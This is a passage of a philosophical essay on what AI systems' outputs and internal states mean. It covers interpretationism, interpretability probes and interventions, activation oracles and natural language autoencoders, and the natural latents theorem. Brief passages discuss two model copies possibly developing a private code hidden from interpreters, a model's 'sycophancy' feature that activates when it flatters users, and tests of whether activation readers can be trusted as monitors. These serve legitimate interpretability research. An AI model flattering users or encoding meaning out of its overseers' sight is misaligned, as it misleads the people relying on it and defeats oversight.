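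The paper also quotes a complaint from Robert Williams's book *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). Williams holds that a subject has the mental states that a correct interpretation attributes to it, but he thinks an actual interpreter's projects and beliefs can't be part of what makes an interpretation correct. Those projects and beliefs have contents too, and explaining those contents by another interpreter would produce "a morass of circularities".

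Cappelen and Dever can avoid the circle if they apply their change only to machines. Human beliefs would get their content in some other way, perhaps by Williamson's original principle, and the content of SmartCredit's outputs would depend on those beliefs. This solution is harder to apply when one program's output goes straight to another program and no person ever reads it, because it isn't clear whose knowledge the interpretation should maximise. The bank's managers still learn something from the eventual decisions, but perhaps nothing that distinguishes one interpretation of the intermediate output from another.

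John Hawthorne suggests a way to give interpreters a role without making content relative to their plans. Anyone interested in whether Lucie will repay is also interested in whether it is true that she will. All agents therefore have some interest in truth, whatever else they care about. This explains why an interpreter should look for contents that can be true or false. But it doesn't help the interpreter choose between an interpretation about loans and one about rent, since there are truths about both.

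Errors raise a different difficulty. Suppose SmartCredit reliably spots bad borrowers but also prints "high risk" for anyone who has just moved house, although these people repay as well as anybody else. Many of its verdicts are false if "high risk" means "likely to default", but all of them are true if it means "likely to default or has just moved house". On the second reading, Lucie, who moved last month, could not complain that her verdict was mistaken, and the bank could apparently gain more knowledge from the verdicts.

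One answer is that a bank deciding whom to lend to has little use for learning that someone is either a bad borrower or new to the neighbourhood. So the interests that made content relative to users also count against contrived readings. But this answer depends on what the users' interests are, and a removals firm might find the contrived reading useful.

A better answer considers what the bank can learn over time. To discover that SmartCredit is wrong about people who move house, and to retrain it, the bank has to keep the meaning of "high risk" fixed while it compares the verdicts with what borrowers do. If the meaning shifted to excuse each new error, the bank would learn little from the comparison. This supports a stable content, such as one anchored by training. A stable content also accounts for the letting agency, which can draw its own conclusions about rent from a verdict about loans.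 But Cappelen and Dever can't have this stability and also let each user's plans settle what an output means. Their principle still lets outputs count as errors if they apply it to whole theories of reference, but users then have less influence over meaning. Applying it to one output at a time gives users much more influence and makes it much harder to say when a system is wrong.

### Radical interpretation of language models

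The reason for turning to the interpreter's knowledge may not apply to language models. If they know things, as Cappelen and Dever now hold, Williamson's principle could apply to them as it does to people. The letting agency's plans would then affect what a model means no more than a listener's plans affect what Alex means.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that before attributing beliefs to a model, an interpretationist would need to show that doing so predicts behaviour accurately, applies in many different circumstances and is easy to use as an explanation. It is easy to say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but this predicts almost nothing, because there is no separate way to tell when an apple wants to fall. People who chatted with ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, might have credited it with beliefs, but treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better. Attributing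 beliefs and intentions to language models gives a manageable explanation of their successes at word problems or at tracking who is who in a story. It explains less when a model contradicts itself or gets the right answer from an accidental pattern in its training data.

Meeting this standard would show that a model has beliefs, but not which ones. The swapped interpretation of "Lucie" and "Simon" predicts the same sentences as the ordinary one, so an interpreter who relies on the model's text alone cannot choose between them and faces the same problem as Quine's linguist.

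In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes giving the interpreter more evidence. Davidson's interpreter works only from behaviour, while Lewis's must work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers adds computational interpretation, which starts from a neural network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task because nobody has that much information about a person, but engineers have nearly all the equivalent information about a neural network.

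Chalmers wants to produce a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might include the goal of winning and a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. He uses a notion of attitude broad enough that even a thermostat can have the goal of reaching 70 degrees, so that he doesn't first have to settle whether machines have minds. Radical interpretation could then apply to systems that have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. Cappelen and Dever mention a similar alternative to the change they propose: one could instead look for a more general evidence-tracking state of which human knowledge is only one variety.

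Even someone who knew all of a model's weights would need a principle for choosing among interpretations, since the weights are the same under every interpretation. Chalmers notes that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave indeterminacies, and that philosophers increasingly combine use with information, meaning what a state correlates with in the world. Williams likewise combines a theory of perception based on biological function with interpretation for the rest of thought. A model that receives Lucie's payment records has a connection to her that it lacks to Simon, and a combined theory can take that connection into account regardless of what any user plans to do with the result.

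We may also need to interpret a language model differently at different times. Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, confronts Davidson's theory with models' ability to perform linguistic tricks and to move between types of discourse in which we use different principles to identify what an utterance means. If a model switches from a credit report to a short story, we should stop applying charity in a way that counts its false sentences about Lucie against an interpretation, because her debts in the story can be invented.

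Some choices between interpretations may have no right answer. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that there might be a great deal of indeterminacy in what language models' words refer to, and that human reference plausibly has some too, though less. Lucie doesn't need to know whether "high risk" classifies her or her file, because the bank would refuse her either way. She has more reason to care whether the label is about her debts or her change of address.

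## What a network's internal states represent

Cappelen and Dever argue that studying SmartCredit's calculations alone cannot reveal whether "high risk" is about Lucie's debts or her change of address, because content depends on a system's surroundings and history. They compare this to searching for the value of money in dollar bills, krone coins and gold doubloons. Someone could examine the atoms, the molecules, the threads in the paper and the ridges on the coins without finding what makes any of it valuable, because that depends on what people do with it.

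Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain neural networks by their internal workings, do more or less what Cappelen and Dever advise against. According to Chalmers, if a neuron typically becomes active in response to cats, these researchers take this to suggest that it represents cats. If increasing the neuron's activity makes a model talk about cats, they count that as further evidence.

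Both sides have a point, because examining a network can provide evidence of what a state is about without revealing what makes it about that. Similarly, a forged banknote is worthless because of who printed it, which isn't a fact about the paper, but a cashier can still spot forgeries by checking the paper for the watermark found in genuine notes.

Cappelen and Dever allow that internal facts may help determine content. Those facts probably have to determine much of the content of a state like the 13,483 that Lucie pointed to. The bank's staff use the printed words "high risk" to talk about borrowers, but nobody has ever used that number to talk about anything. If the number is connected to her income, the connection runs through the network, and someone has to look inside to find it.

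### Three conditions for representing a property

Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out conditions that researchers can test. They apply to activations, the numbers that a network's neurons produce as it processes an input. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if:

- the activations carry information about the property,
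- the network uses that information to perform its task, and
- the activations can be wrong about the property in a particular case.

Harding offers these as building blocks that many philosophical theories share, including function-based ones, and not as a complete theory.

Carrying information is the easiest condition to meet. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, to take an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), although nothing in the tree uses them to keep count. To find out whether activations carry information about a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the property from the activations. The information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is

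*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the initial uncertainty about the property and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. Suppose half of a set of sentences have a singular subject and half a plural one, so the initial uncertainty is one bit. A probe's expected log loss (measured in bits) can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If the loss is 0.2 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is singular.

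A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a tiny version of SmartCredit has two neurons in its middle layer. One copies the applicant's income. The other outputs 1 if she follows fans of French film on Twitter and 0 if she doesn't, but its connection to the final score has a weight of zero. A probe could tell perfectly from the second neuron whether Lucie follows these fans, but that makes no difference to her score. If the bank relied on the probe to explain her score, its explanation would be false. The bank could discover the mistake by switching the neuron from 1 to 0 and seeing that the score stays the same.

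Interventions are harder in real networks, where the same activations carry information about many properties. Harding proposes changing the activations so that probes for one property become less certain while probes for other properties give roughly the same answers as before. If the network was using the information, its output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If researchers remove the information about singular and plural and the split becomes 50–50, the model was probably using it. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, they have disturbed something else. Researchers can't check every other property, so Harding treats such evidence as a matter of degree.

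A similar test can check an explanation of a model's error. Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects the model has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher can push the activations towards "noun" and leave everything else unchanged. If the explanation is right, the model should now give a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical.

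Chalmers describes a real case in which an intervention supported a probe's result. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, and a probe could detect from its activations whether a particular square held a black tile. When the researchers changed those activations to ones that the probe linked to a white tile, the network made moves that were more appropriate for a white tile on that square.

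Some philosophers reject parts of Harding's list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about what a system represents less general, and that the possibility of error isn't needed to diagnose representation. Chalmers also thinks that the possibility of error is a test for theories of content, not something that determines content. Errors are still useful when two properties nearly always occur together, because a case where only one occurs may be a mistake on one interpretation and correct on the other. Errors in representation can also help explain a network's failures. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a small network that compares inputs and sometimes gives the wrong label, perhaps partly because a circuit inside it represented two different inputs as the same.

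### The vector grounding problem

Harding's examples are mostly properties of sentences, and she deliberately takes the network's task as given. This leaves open how a state inside a language model could be about dogs and not just about the word "dog". Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, trace this question to a thought experiment that Stevan Harnad published in 1990. In it, someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more unfamiliar characters. A language model computes with vectors, which also seem to lead only to other vectors.

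Researchers use "grounding" for at least five different things:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to something in the world, such as "dog" to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perceptions and movements, such as the sight of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to other representations, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the process by which speakers establish common ground.
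- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem, because other kinds of grounding connect representations only to more representations. They imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A network trained on millions of these recordings would connect the word "dog" with the look and sound of dogs. But it would still only predict the next piece of a recording, much as a language model predicts the next token, so something else would have to make its internal states refer to dogs.

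Some theories of mental content hold that a state represents a thing only if it carries information about that thing through a causal connection, and acquired the function of doing so through selection or learning. On this view, some neurons in the visual system represent edges because evolution selected them for responding to edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there because it has failed to perform that function.

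Text carries information about the world. In one experiment, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colours, and it was then good at producing codes for others. The model's colour words seem to be related to each other in much the same way as the colours are. Rhee thinks any referential grounding in language models will come about through relations like these, which are in the text because people talk about the world. But a structure that matches the colours could also match other things, so Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to a model's history, especially the stage of training in which people reward its answers.

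Rewarding a model for true answers about dogs can give an internal state the function of tracking dogs only if the model has such a state and the state contributes to its answers. Researchers have to look inside the model to find that out. They also need to know how the model was rewarded, or they can't tell whether the state is supposed to track dogs or whatever people like to hear about dogs.

### What the stop sign detector detects

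The programmers of Cappelen and Dever's stop sign detector trained it on two piles of photographs, one with stop signs and one without. The network learned to respond to a very complicated property of the pixels, which Cappelen and Dever call S. Most photographs in the first pile have S, and most in the second do not.

A few pieces of coloured tape on a stop sign, or pixel changes too faint for the human eye to see, can change how a network classifies a photograph of the sign. Cappelen and Dever point out that calling this a mistake assumes that the network's output is about stop signs. If the output is instead about another property, S, that overlapped with stop signs in training, it may be correct for the altered photograph too.

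The network's response to S doesn't settle whether the detector's light is about S or stop signs. Anything that detects distant objects does so by responding to something nearer. A person's eyes respond to patterns of light, and a rubber snake can fool them, but the person still has a visual experience of a snake. The detector's training also suggests that its light is about stop signs rather than S. The programmers labelled the photographs by whether they showed a stop sign, so if the light stayed dark for a stop sign without S, that counted as an error in training. On Cappelen and Dever's own theory, then, the altered photographs seem to show that the detector is unreliable, not that its light is about something other than stop signs. However, training can't rule out that the light is about some other property that matches the labels perfectly.

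Cappelen and Dever use the altered photographs mainly against the evidence-only view, on which the light has no content and is evidence of a stop sign only in the way smoke is evidence of fire. Their worry that past agreement may be a coincidence applies to the link between S and stop signs. We know that S causes the light to blink, but not that S and stop signs go together outside the training photographs. Two networks trained on the same photographs can respond to very different properties that happen to agree in every case so far.

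This reply seems too strong. Photographs of stop signs presumably tend to have S because of how stop signs look, so the overlap is unlikely to be pure coincidence. Someone who holds the evidence-only view can say that the light is good evidence on an ordinary road and poor evidence where people tamper with signs. On this view the light is never wrong, though it can mislead, as smoke from a stage machine might lead someone to think there is a fire.

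Cappelen and Dever admit that their argument is not conclusive. They conjecture that a satisfactory theory of when such outputs are reliable evidence would be close to a theory of content. This is plausible. The light is better evidence of S than of stop signs, so a defender of the evidence-only view will probably have to cite the training labels or the detector's purpose to explain why a blink without a stop sign is a failure. A theory of content would rely on the same facts.

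### From concepts to beliefs and goals

The evidence-only view is harder to apply to a system with many internal states that work together. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system might represent that banks often refuse loans to a certain group as something it has learned or as a goal. Chalmers's thought log therefore has to record a system's attitudes to propositions as well as its active concepts, and he calls this programme propositional interpretability.

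He thinks that existing methods make only partial progress. One is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to find where the language model GPT-J represents the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stopped answering "Paris", then restored the original activations at different layers to see which brought the answer back. After they edited the layer they found, the model's answers placed the tower in Rome, and its advice for seeing the tower was to fly there. But the edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed something that affects many answers but is more limited than an ordinary belief.

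Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations using many units, only a few of which are active at once. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used one with 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model talk obsessively about the bridge. This unit seems to meet the conditions of information and use, though other bridges could also activate it. When Claude was used to interpret the units, just under half seemed interpretable. Even an interpretable unit may not stand for a concept. For example, a "sycophancy" unit is active when the model flatters people, but people can flatter without thinking about flattery, and perhaps the model can too.

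A list of the concepts active in a model doesn't show how they combine into propositions. Feng and colleagues trained probes to detect names and countries in a model's activations and match those that belong together, so that they could read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method only works for kinds of propositions that researchers have chosen in advance, and it isn't obvious how to extend it to goals.

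Chalmers accepts that externalism complicates his programme. When the interpreter doesn't know the relevant facts about the system's surroundings, he suggests using contents that depend less on them, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". This is a reasonable compromise for predicting what a system will do. It is less helpful to Lucie, because "the applicant in this file" doesn't identify which customer the verdict is about.

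### Describing activations in words

Some researchers now train language models to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues insert one model's activations into another model's prompt, along with a question about them. They train the second model on questions with known answers, such as what text came before or after the activations.

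Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, mostly avoid the need for known answers. One copy of a model turns an activation into a description in English, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. After a first stage in which the copies learn from summaries of text, the researchers train them together to make the result as close as possible to the original. The score is

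1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean),

so it is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Their systems reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is correct, because the two copies might have developed a private code in which "rabbit" stands for mice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, changed their order and translated them into French, and the reconstructions were only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code that depends on particular English words. But if the copies consistently used "rabbit" for mice and "mouse" for rabbits, the swap could survive translation, much as the swapped interpretation of "Lucie" and "Simon" preserves the truth of every sentence.

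An intervention can test for this. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Descriptions of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before writing the line. The researchers edited a description by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They converted both versions into activations and called the difference between them Δ. They then changed the model's own activation *h* at the line break to

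*h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of the vector *h* and α sets the size of the change relative to it. With a large enough α, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment helps rule this out. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of a single activation, averaged the resulting changes and applied the average to that activation. They did this ten times, with new descriptions each time. The model became much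 more likely to give an odd number, and the edit had a larger effect than a random change. Since neither "reward" nor "penalty" names an odd number, the descriptions had probably captured information the model was using to choose its answer.

Individual claims in the descriptions are less trustworthy. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring points in the text were more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they can't check claims about a model's unstated beliefs this way.

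Researchers can sometimes check descriptions of a network's internal states against other evidence. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that someone had translated prompts in its training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples in the data, which independently supports the descriptions.

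The model that writes the descriptions may also be filling in what it already knows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that it was possible to do well on a common test without access to the other model's internal states, and that descriptions often reflected the describer's own knowledge. Using two copies of the same model makes this hard to detect, since they know the same things. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own experiments.

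An activation oracle's description of a model's internal states is more convincing if the oracle couldn't have guessed it. Researchers can train a model on a secret word that never appears in its outputs, then ask the oracle for the word. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested four oracles this way and compared five methods of estimating each oracle's confidence, with 6,000 samples for each combination. Having the oracle score every word on a list of possible answers gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones, but it requires someone to think of the right word in advance.

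An oracle can also miss something that is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words. If an oracle never mentions Lucie's change of address, the bank can't conclude that the change had no effect on her score.

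## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

An activation oracle may also fail to mention a concept because the model doesn't have it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes it as possible in principle, but unlikely, that a network's concepts are so unlike ours that no faithful mapping between them exists. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model of the world, without looking inside the other agent.

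They treat concepts as latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it observes, as a doctor might explain a fever and a cough by an infection.

### The two conditions

Alice and Bob both model two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and agree on the probability of every combination of values. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable *A*, and Bob explains them with a latent variable *B*, which may be quite different from *A*. Quine's point about translation applies here too, since two agents can make identical predictions and still have different internal models.

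Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's latent variable to explain the whole connection between the two observations. Once Alice knows *A*, learning *X*₁ tells her nothing more about *X*₂:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = P(*X*₁ | *A*) × P(*X*₂ | *A*).

They call this condition mediation, and *B* has to meet it as well. Their other condition, redundancy, is that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent variable. For Alice's, this means that there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ such that

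*A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) with probability 1.

A natural latent is a latent variable that meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close. Anyone can estimate it very precisely from one portion of the gas. Once they know it, the movements of the molecules in that portion are practically no help in predicting those in a distant portion.

The theorem has two directions:

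- If *A* is a natural latent, then it is a function of *B*, whichever latent variable Bob uses.
- If *A* meets the mediation condition but not the redundancy condition, there is some latent variable Bob could be using that does not determine *A*.

In the second case, Bob may still happen to use a latent variable that determines Alice's, but she can't be sure of this unless she knows more about him.

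### Why the theorem holds

Suppose *A* is a natural latent, so Alice can compute it as *f*₁(*X*₁) or as *f*₂(*X*₂). Bob assigns the observations the same probabilities as Alice, so these two quantities are always equal in his model too. In his model, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *B*, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. Since these two quantities are equal, each is independent of itself given *B*.

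A quantity can be independent of itself only if its value is certain. Let *q* be the probability, given *B*, that *A* has some particular value. The probability that *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) both have that value is *q*, because they are always equal. It is also *q* × *q*, because they are independent given *B*. So *q* = *q*², which means *q* is 0 or 1. Anyone who knows *B* can therefore work out *A*.

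For the other direction, Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent variable. This is allowed because someone who already knows *X*₁ learns nothing about *X*₂ by hearing *X*₁ again. For Alice's guarantee to cover this case, *X*₁ alone must determine *A*. Bob could also use *X*₂, so *X*₂ alone must determine *A* too. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

A reader of the online version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that this direction depends on assuming *A* meets the mediation condition. Otherwise Alice could choose a constant, such as the number 7, which anyone can work out from anything but which explains nothing.

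### A lamp and two unreliable bits

For example, each of two cameras in one room might record whether a lamp is on and whether there is a fly on its own lens. The lamp is on half the time, each lens has a fly on it half the time, and these three events are independent. If *L* stands for the lamp and *F*₁ and *F*₂ for the flies, the observations are *X*₁ = (*L*, *F*₁) and *X*₂ = (*L*, *F*₂). The lamp is a natural latent because either camera shows whether it is on, and someone who knows whether it is on can learn nothing about one fly from the other.

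Bob might explain the recordings by keeping track of *F*₁ and a bit *D*, which is 1 if *L* and *F*₁ differ and 0 if they match. Neither bit alone gives any information about the lamp, but together they determine its state, because *L* equals *F*₁ when *D* is 0 and is the opposite when *D* is 1. So Alice can recover her concept from Bob's latent variable, though a researcher who checked its bits one at a time would miss it.

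Now suppose that each observation is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the two bits agree 90% of the time. All four combinations are possible, so redundancy would require *f*₁(0) and *f*₁(1) each to equal both *f*₂(0) and *f*₂(1), and *A* would have to be a constant. A constant can't explain why the bits usually agree, so there is no natural latent.

Alice might use the first bit as her latent variable and Bob the second. Both choices meet the mediation condition, and their predictions are identical, but Bob's bit leaves

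−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

of uncertainty about Alice's, where complete ignorance would be 1 bit. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, proves a general result that makes 0.47 bits the most uncertainty that either observed bit can leave about any quantity computed from the two.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) uses measures from information theory to explain the difference between the examples. Gács and Körner measured how much information we can work out with certainty from either observation alone. Wyner measured the least information that a latent variable can carry about the observations while fully explaining their connection. Mutual information, which is how much we can learn about one observation from the other, is never smaller than the first measure or larger than the second.

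| Measure | Cameras and lamp | Bits that agree 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gács and Körner's | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| Wyner's | 1 bit | 0.873 bits |

An exact natural latent exists only if the first and last measures are equal, and a little noise can make them unequal. If a random bit replaces one camera's report about the lamp 1% of the time, mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but Gács and Körner's measure falls to zero. Almost any real measurement contains some noise, so the theorem would have few practical uses if it required the conditions to hold exactly.

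### When the conditions hold only roughly

Fortunately, Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Let *m* be the information that the two observations still give about each other once Bob's latent variable is known. Let *r* be the most uncertainty that either observation leaves, on average, about Alice's. Then

uncertainty about *A* given *B* ≤ *m* + 2*r*.

In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which tells her whether most of the flips were heads. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is Bob's latent variable, and the first median is Alice's. The flips are independent given the bias, so *m* is 0. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, so *r* is 0.058, and the bias determines that median to within about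 0.12 bits. Because the first batch determines its own median exactly, a more careful version of the proof halves this bound to 0.058 bits.

An average uncertainty of 0.12 bits means the best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time. But most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are very nearly fair, and for those even the exact bias is little help in guessing which side came up more often. Translation can therefore fail in particular cases even when an approximate guarantee holds.

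The median is not a natural latent because it doesn't distinguish 510 heads from 900. Carol can know the median and still learn a lot about the second batch from the first. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to work better, and they use the bias of a die whose rolls are split into two long batches as an example of an approximate natural latent.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) finds that the second batch still adds about half a bit of information about the bias to what the first provides, however long the two batches are. This is because doubling the number of rolls halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit whatever the starting number. Rounding the bias would reduce this extra information, since two long batches would usually give the same rounded value. But the rounded value would no longer explain the whole connection between the batches.

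The post shows that this trade-off is general. Call what *X*₂ adds about a latent variable *A*, for someone who already knows *X*₁, a remainder, and likewise what *X*₁ adds for someone who knows *X*₂. For any pair of observations,

sum of the two remainders = *I*(*A*; *X*₁, *X*₂) − *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂) + *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | *A*),

where *I* is mutual information. The last term is zero if *A* explains the whole connection. For the bits that agree 90% of the time, the simplest full explanation then leaves remainders that add up to 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits.

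When two observations follow a joint normal distribution, the remainders for the best full explanation each grow towards half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, and are zero only when the observations are identical. Accepting some unexplained connection reduces the larger of the two kinds of error to about a fifth of a bit at high correlations. Half a bit is small compared with the information that highly correlated observations share. The remainder is a more serious obstacle when the observations share little information, because it can then exceed the total they share.

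These remainders belong to a looser version of redundancy, which requires only that the second observation add little to the first. One reader gave the example of a bathroom's temperature. A fogged mirror doesn't reveal the exact temperature, but once you have seen it, your goose pimples may add almost nothing to what you know about the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever some latent variable roughly meets the looser conditions, another one meets the strict conditions about as well. In the bathroom, that second variable could be whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog.

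*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) announced a proof, but one step was invalid. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) described counterexamples to that step and failed attempts to repair it, and a new proof followed in August 2026. The error did not affect the translation theorem, which uses the strict conditions throughout. The new proof makes the theorem more widely useful by showing that when a latent variable meets only the looser conditions, there is another that the theorem covers.

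### What Alice and Bob have to agree on

The approximate theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows what can go wrong when their predictions differ. In its example, a million random bits go into a communication line. Alice is almost certain that the line works and the same bits will come out, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and the output will be unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰.

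By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits. Yet Alice's approximate natural latent is the whole message, while Bob needs no latent variable because he expects no connection to explain, so their concepts differ by a million bits. Wentworth and Lorell found a way to construct latent variables that limits the error, but the error it allows grows with the number of observations.

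Several readers doubted that this was a flaw, since people with such different beliefs about the line ought to use different concepts. Experience would also quickly bring Alice's and Bob's beliefs closer together. If the first 60 bits came out as they went in, Bob would have to conclude that the line almost certainly worked. The example is more worrying for situations new to both parties, where a person and an AI system could have very different expectations and no evidence yet to correct them.

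A result for approximate agreement would be valuable because, as one reader observed, it would mean that even a far more intelligent system must have something close to our concepts wherever its predictions are only slightly better than ours. One of the paper's authors agreed, and added that a version of the theory based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, tolerates small disagreements.

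Alice and Bob also have to divide what they observe in the same way. Suppose Bob sorts the recordings by subject instead of by camera, so that his first observation consists of both reports about the lamp and his second consists of both reports about the flies. The two observations are unrelated, so he needs no latent variable to connect them, and Alice can't recover the lamp from a latent variable he doesn't have. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observations as separated in space or time, which is a natural division for physical objects. It is less obvious which division a person walking around a city shares with a language model that has read about it.

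### Many concepts at once

Alice and Bob may each have many latent variables, but the theorem treats each agent's variables as a single bundle. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) compares Wentworth and Lorell's theory with Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which attaches each latent variable to the group of observations it helps to explain. For any group of observations, the latent variables that contribute to it should contain as little information as possible beyond the observations. In the ideal case, they contain no extra information, and any single observation determines every latent variable attached to it.

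Two agents who both organise their concepts this way can translate between them, though translating one concept sometimes requires several of the other agent's. For example, suppose Alice and Bob both see a collection of street photographs from one country, and each picture reveals the country and the city. Alice has a latent variable for the country and another for each city, such as "Marseille". Bob also has one for the country, but he records each city only by its rank in size. Alice's "Marseille" follows from Bob's "second-largest city" and "France" together, but not from "second-largest city" alone. In general, each of Alice's variables is a function of Bob's variable for the same group of photographs and his variables for larger groups that include it. The result about natural latents is the special case in which a single latent variable covers all the observations.

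In practice, exact organisation of this kind is as unlikely as an exact natural latent. When it holds only roughly, information can leak into neighbouring concepts, and Alice may need more of Bob's variables to recover one of hers.

### Whether the person or the AI system is Alice

In general, the theorem guarantees a translation only from Bob's latent variable to Alice's. If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other, so concepts can be translated in both directions.

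If the person is Alice, her concept has to be a natural latent, but the AI system's concepts don't. They can be far more detailed than hers, as long as they explain the connection between the observations. This is the case that matters to a researcher looking for a human concept inside a network. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader suggested a related use, in which an AI system makes new observations and people work out the quantity they care about from its internal state, without seeing the observations. The same reader warned that people often care about things that ordinary sensors fall far short of determining. Whether Lucie intends to repay her loan may be one of them, since neither her bank records nor her social media accounts would reveal it for certain.

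If the AI system is Alice and its concept is a natural latent, people could in principle define that concept in terms of their own, provided that their latent variables explain the whole connection between the observations and their predictions match the system's. When the system has discovered a pattern nobody else has noticed, usually neither condition holds, so translation is not guaranteed for the concepts that people would most need the system to explain.

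To apply either case to today's language models, someone would first have to identify which activations serve as latent variables, and for which observations. When asked about applications to AI safety, one of the paper's authors replied that anyone trying to apply the results directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused".

### Finding the translation and knowing what it is about

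A translation that the theorem guarantees may still be impractical to compute. Suppose both observations contain the same two large prime numbers. Alice's latent variable is the pair of primes, and Bob's is their product. Both are natural latents, and each determines the other. Multiplying Alice's primes to get Bob's number is easy, but recovering the primes from the product takes far more computation with the usual methods. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that communication poses a related problem, since agents still have to find out which words stand for which natural latents.

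A perfect translation doesn't guarantee shared reference either. If Bob's latent variable were everything the first camera recorded, you could work out from it whether the lamp was on, even if Bob had no concept of a lamp.

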